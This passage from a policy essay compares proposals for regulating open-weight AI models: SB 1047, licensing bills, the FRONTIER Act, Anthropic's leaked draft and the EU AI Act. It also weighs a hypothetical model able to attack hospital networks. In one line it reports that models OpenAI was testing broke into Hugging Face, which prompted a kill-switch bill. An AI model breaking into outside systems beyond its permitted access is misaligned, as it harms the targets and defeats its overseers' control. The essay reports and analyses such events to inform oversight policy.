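Everyone in this debate can accept some kind of testing, but they disagree about who does it and what happens when a model fails. A rule that only requires developers to publish their results lets customers judge for themselves, but advocates of permissionless innovation object if officials can block a release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

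Sacks has also warned that rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies, as Axios reported. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses this concern. In June, Anthropic had proposed covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026).

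The same rules would often be harder for an open release to meet. An open developer has to get safeguards right the first time, because it can't correct them after launch as a closed developer can. Testers would also have to assume that someone will train away the open model's refusals. The same model might therefore pass as a paid service and fail as a download, even if the testers had no prejudice against openness.

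### Duties to monitor or shut down copies

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. How much the shutdown requirement demanded of developers depended on a few words about copies of the models.

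Critics of an early version of the bill said its shutdown requirement would ban open-source AI, because a developer can't shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Its supporters then limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled. That made open release possible again, though developers would still have had to consider what others might do with modified copies.

Supporters also argued that the bill would require little of most open developers. Under the version described in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a developer who concluded that a model could not cause massive harm could claim an exemption by sending the state its reasons. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, was sceptical at first but decided that opponents had misrepresented what was "actually a pretty good bill". Newsom's main stated objection concerned model size rather than openness.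 He thought the bill would give people false confidence, because it regulated models by size even though smaller ones might be used in riskier ways.

A duty to monitor copies would be harder to fix this way, because people who run a model at home can leave out any monitoring software. If the software did work, it would expose Gladstein's dissident. Lawmakers who want monitoring therefore have to place the duty on companies that host models, because those companies can see their own customers.

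The idea of a shutdown power returned in July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a proposal to let the federal government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power could work well against a model on OpenAI's servers. With an open model, the government could stop official downloads and order American hosts to stop serving it, but copies in the United States and abroad would keep running.

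### Licences to release a model

Under a licensing system, developers must satisfy the government before they can legally release a model. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, for a new federal agency that would cover the most capable systems, hold emergency powers and be able to monitor hardware.

A later Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Deploying a model without complying would be illegal, and the bill explicitly counts open-source release as deployment. By September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI legislation,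 Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Licensing makes the most sense for mistakes that nobody can reverse, and publishing dangerous weights is one. The government licenses nuclear power stations for similar reasons. Inspectors can watch the site and fuel that a nuclear operator needs, but an unlicensed AI developer abroad can simply publish weights online. A licence would restrict American developers most and give officials power over which companies can compete. Civil libertarians would also object on free-speech grounds, as they did to licences for encryption code.

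### The two American bills

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would license auditors instead of models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release.
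- Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also let a licensed auditor judge whether the plan works well enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

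The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer offers a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold a model as a service for a year could not publish the weights based only on its old report. The bill also requires developers to secure their weights, but only "nonpublic" ones, so this duty does not ban publishing.

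The bill also makes it harder for developers to justify each new model by pointing to the previous freely available one. A developer may disregard information that people could find elsewhere in similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. Lawyers could still dispute the meaning of a separate phrase about help that is "not publicly available".

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. The order would normally cover modified versions too, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. Someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the model could keep using it on their own, so an order would be much more effective before publication than after.

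On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The two proposals define catastrophe similarly, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but they give the government very different powers:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Auditors with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves |
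| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal court, if the department persuades it |
| What happens to state laws | Congress overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Congress overrides similar rules, and states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. A court would have to consider how an order to stop the model might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of not issuing one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim does credit Anthropic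 with better rules on security and on models that escape containment.

The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 in June with no public process. One argument for involving a judge is that officials would find it harder to punish a company they dislike. Small open developers need that protection more than Anthropic does, because they have fewer lawyers. But a court case works better for closed models than for open ones. If a judge takes two weeks to decide, the government can still shut down a closed service afterwards, while a ruling on an open model comes too late if the developer has already published the weights.

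Anthropic soon promised changes. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said the draft translated the company's June proposals for a few congressional offices, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In early December, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026). He also said that it fell short of a formal bill.

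The FRONTIER Act has made little progress either. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. It was still the main AI safety bill before Congress in late October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senators were drafting a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and require AI companies to take reasonable care to avoid harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October and wants a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen.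 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

### Europe's lighter duties for open models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements, but not the last two, if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence.

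The reasoning is that people who have the model can find out much of what the documentation would tell them. This works well for a small model, but less well for facts about training, which nobody can read from the weights.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are public. The largest version of Llama 3.1 passed that threshold in 2024. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

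Europe requires less paperwork for ordinary open models but still requires safety work on the most powerful ones. Amodei proposes something similar, except that his tests would come before release and a failure could block it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that regulators should consider what a model can do and which controls they can enforce, as well as whether it is open.

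### Where the camps stand

In this table, S marks a position that a prominent member of the camp has stated, and I marks an inference from the camp's principles. "Private users" refers to civil libertarians such as Gladstein and Van Valkenburgh.

| Camp | US ban on Chinese models | Tests before release | Shutdown of copies | Licence to release | Chip or distillation limits | Lighter duties for open models |
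|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software freedom | No (I) | Perhaps (I) | Only by the user (S) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes, if fully free (I) |
| Responsible-use licences | No (I) | Yes (I) | For violators (I) | Perhaps (I) | Perhaps (I) | Yes (I) |
| Open science | No (I) | Yes, with public results (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes, if data is disclosed (I) |
| Permissionless innovation | No (S) | Not as a condition (S) | No (S) | No (S) | No to distillation limits (S) | Yes (I) |
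| Private users | No (I) | Perhaps (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) |
| Critics of large companies | No (I) | Yes (S) | Where possible (I) | Perhaps (I) | Divided (I) | No (S) |
| Public AI | No (I) | Yes, by a public body (I) | Where possible (I) | Perhaps (I) | Divided (I) | Yes (I) |
| National independence | Depends on the country (I) | Yes, at home (I) | Not by foreigners (S) | Yes, at home (I) | Not against them (I) | Yes (I) |
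| Restriction | No (S) | Yes (S) | Block release instead (S) | Divided (S) | Yes (S) | Only for weaker models (S) |

Critics of large companies distrust an exemption for open developers that large companies asked for, and Talat feared that it would pass compliance work down to smaller businesses. In September 2026, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models, with no exception for open ones. Small projects do have less money for compliance, but a rule can exempt developers because they are small, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, instead of because they are open.

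Anthropic opposes a ban, although it supports many other restrictions, because Amodei thinks the danger comes from what a model can do and who gets hold of it, while a ban would restrict models by nationality. The company also benefits from being able to say that it doesn't want the protection a ban would give it, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

Whether the software-freedom camp accepts a rule depends on whom it restricts. Stallman's principles do not clearly forbid requiring developers to test a model, because users are still free once they have it. A shutdown switch controlled by someone other than the user would violate those principles even if nobody ever used it, which is why the Free Software Foundation objects to central control of shutoffs.

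Advocates of national independence can disagree about the same measure. An American in this camp might support chip controls on China, while a Brazilian might see them as proof that Brazil could face similar controls.

### A finished model that helps attackers

Suppose an American company has spent $2 billion on AI and plans to publish the weights of a new model on Monday. On the Thursday before, its tests show that the model can take over the computer networks of ordinary hospitals. Two existing closed models have this ability but usually refuse to use it, and no existing open model has it.

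If the FRONTIER Act were law, the company would have to publish an account of this risk with the weights. It would need a yearly audit, but it has not spent enough to need a licensed auditor to judge its safety plan. The company would make the decision itself unless Commerce officials learned of the danger and acted by Monday.

Advocates of restriction would tell the developer to withhold the weights and give limited access to hospitals' software suppliers. Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model first, because if both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their repairs. Open release can give defenders a model only as good as the attackers'. His conclusion assumes that hospitals will use the extra time to install repairs, and limited access achieves little if they don't.

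Someone who followed Thierer would probably warn the suppliers, wait a few weeks and then release the model. This assumes that hospitals can recover from the resulting attacks and that criminals will soon get a similar model anyway. Astral Codex Ten reports the popular version of the second claim, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". But in this case criminals do not have such a model yet, and the company would be giving it to them. Thierer's own exception for irreversible harm might also apply if patients would die in the attacks.

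Van Valkenburgh's reasoning also leads to release, on the premise that a few companies with exclusive control of powerful AI are more dangerous than criminal gangs. This case is a poor test of that premise, because a dissident can plan a protest with an older open model and would lose little if the company waited a few months.

Stallman thinks developers wrong people by giving them software without the four freedoms, but the GNU Project has never required programmers to publish what they write for themselves. Under his principles, the company could therefore publish the weights under a free licence or never let anybody use the model. It could not rent the model to selected hospitals, the option that advocates of restriction prefer. Sharing copies under a free licence with selected suppliers would not restrict access for long, because any of them could immediately publish the weights.

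Supporters of responsible-use licences could add a clause forbidding cyberattacks, but a ransomware gang would ignore it. These supporters should therefore advise against publishing the weights of a model that could help with such attacks, even though they would be willing to publish a model whose main danger was that a respectable company might use it to screen job applicants.

Open-science advocates would want outsiders to study how the model acquired the skill. Those who think vetted researchers are enough can accept limited access. Those who want research open to everyone, as Recht does, might prefer to publish an earlier checkpoint, along with its data and code, from before the model could attack hospitals. That would take longer, but scientists would learn more from it than from the final weights.

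Critics of large companies would ask why the company should be allowed to sell the model as a service if it is too dangerous to publish. They would hold back both the service and the download until independent testers had examined them, because they do not trust a company to judge a product it expects to profit from. The testers might allow the service but not the download if the safeguards worked on the company's servers. Supporters of public AI would accept this but want a public agency to choose the first users, so that a rural clinic's supplier could apply on the same terms as Microsoft.

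Advocates of national independence would decide based on which country's hospitals they want to protect. An American official would want American agencies and allies to have the model first. A Portuguese official would see this limited access as another service that Washington could cut off. That official might prefer publication despite the risk, especially if Portuguese hospitals were not among those given access.

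Suppose the company withholds the weights, and a Chinese developer then publishes a model with the same capability. Advocates of restriction would lose most of their reason to keep refusing, since attackers could already download an equivalent. Those who follow Thierer would tell the company to publish at once. The critics of large companies would still want the independent tests, and Stallman would still object to renting the model out.
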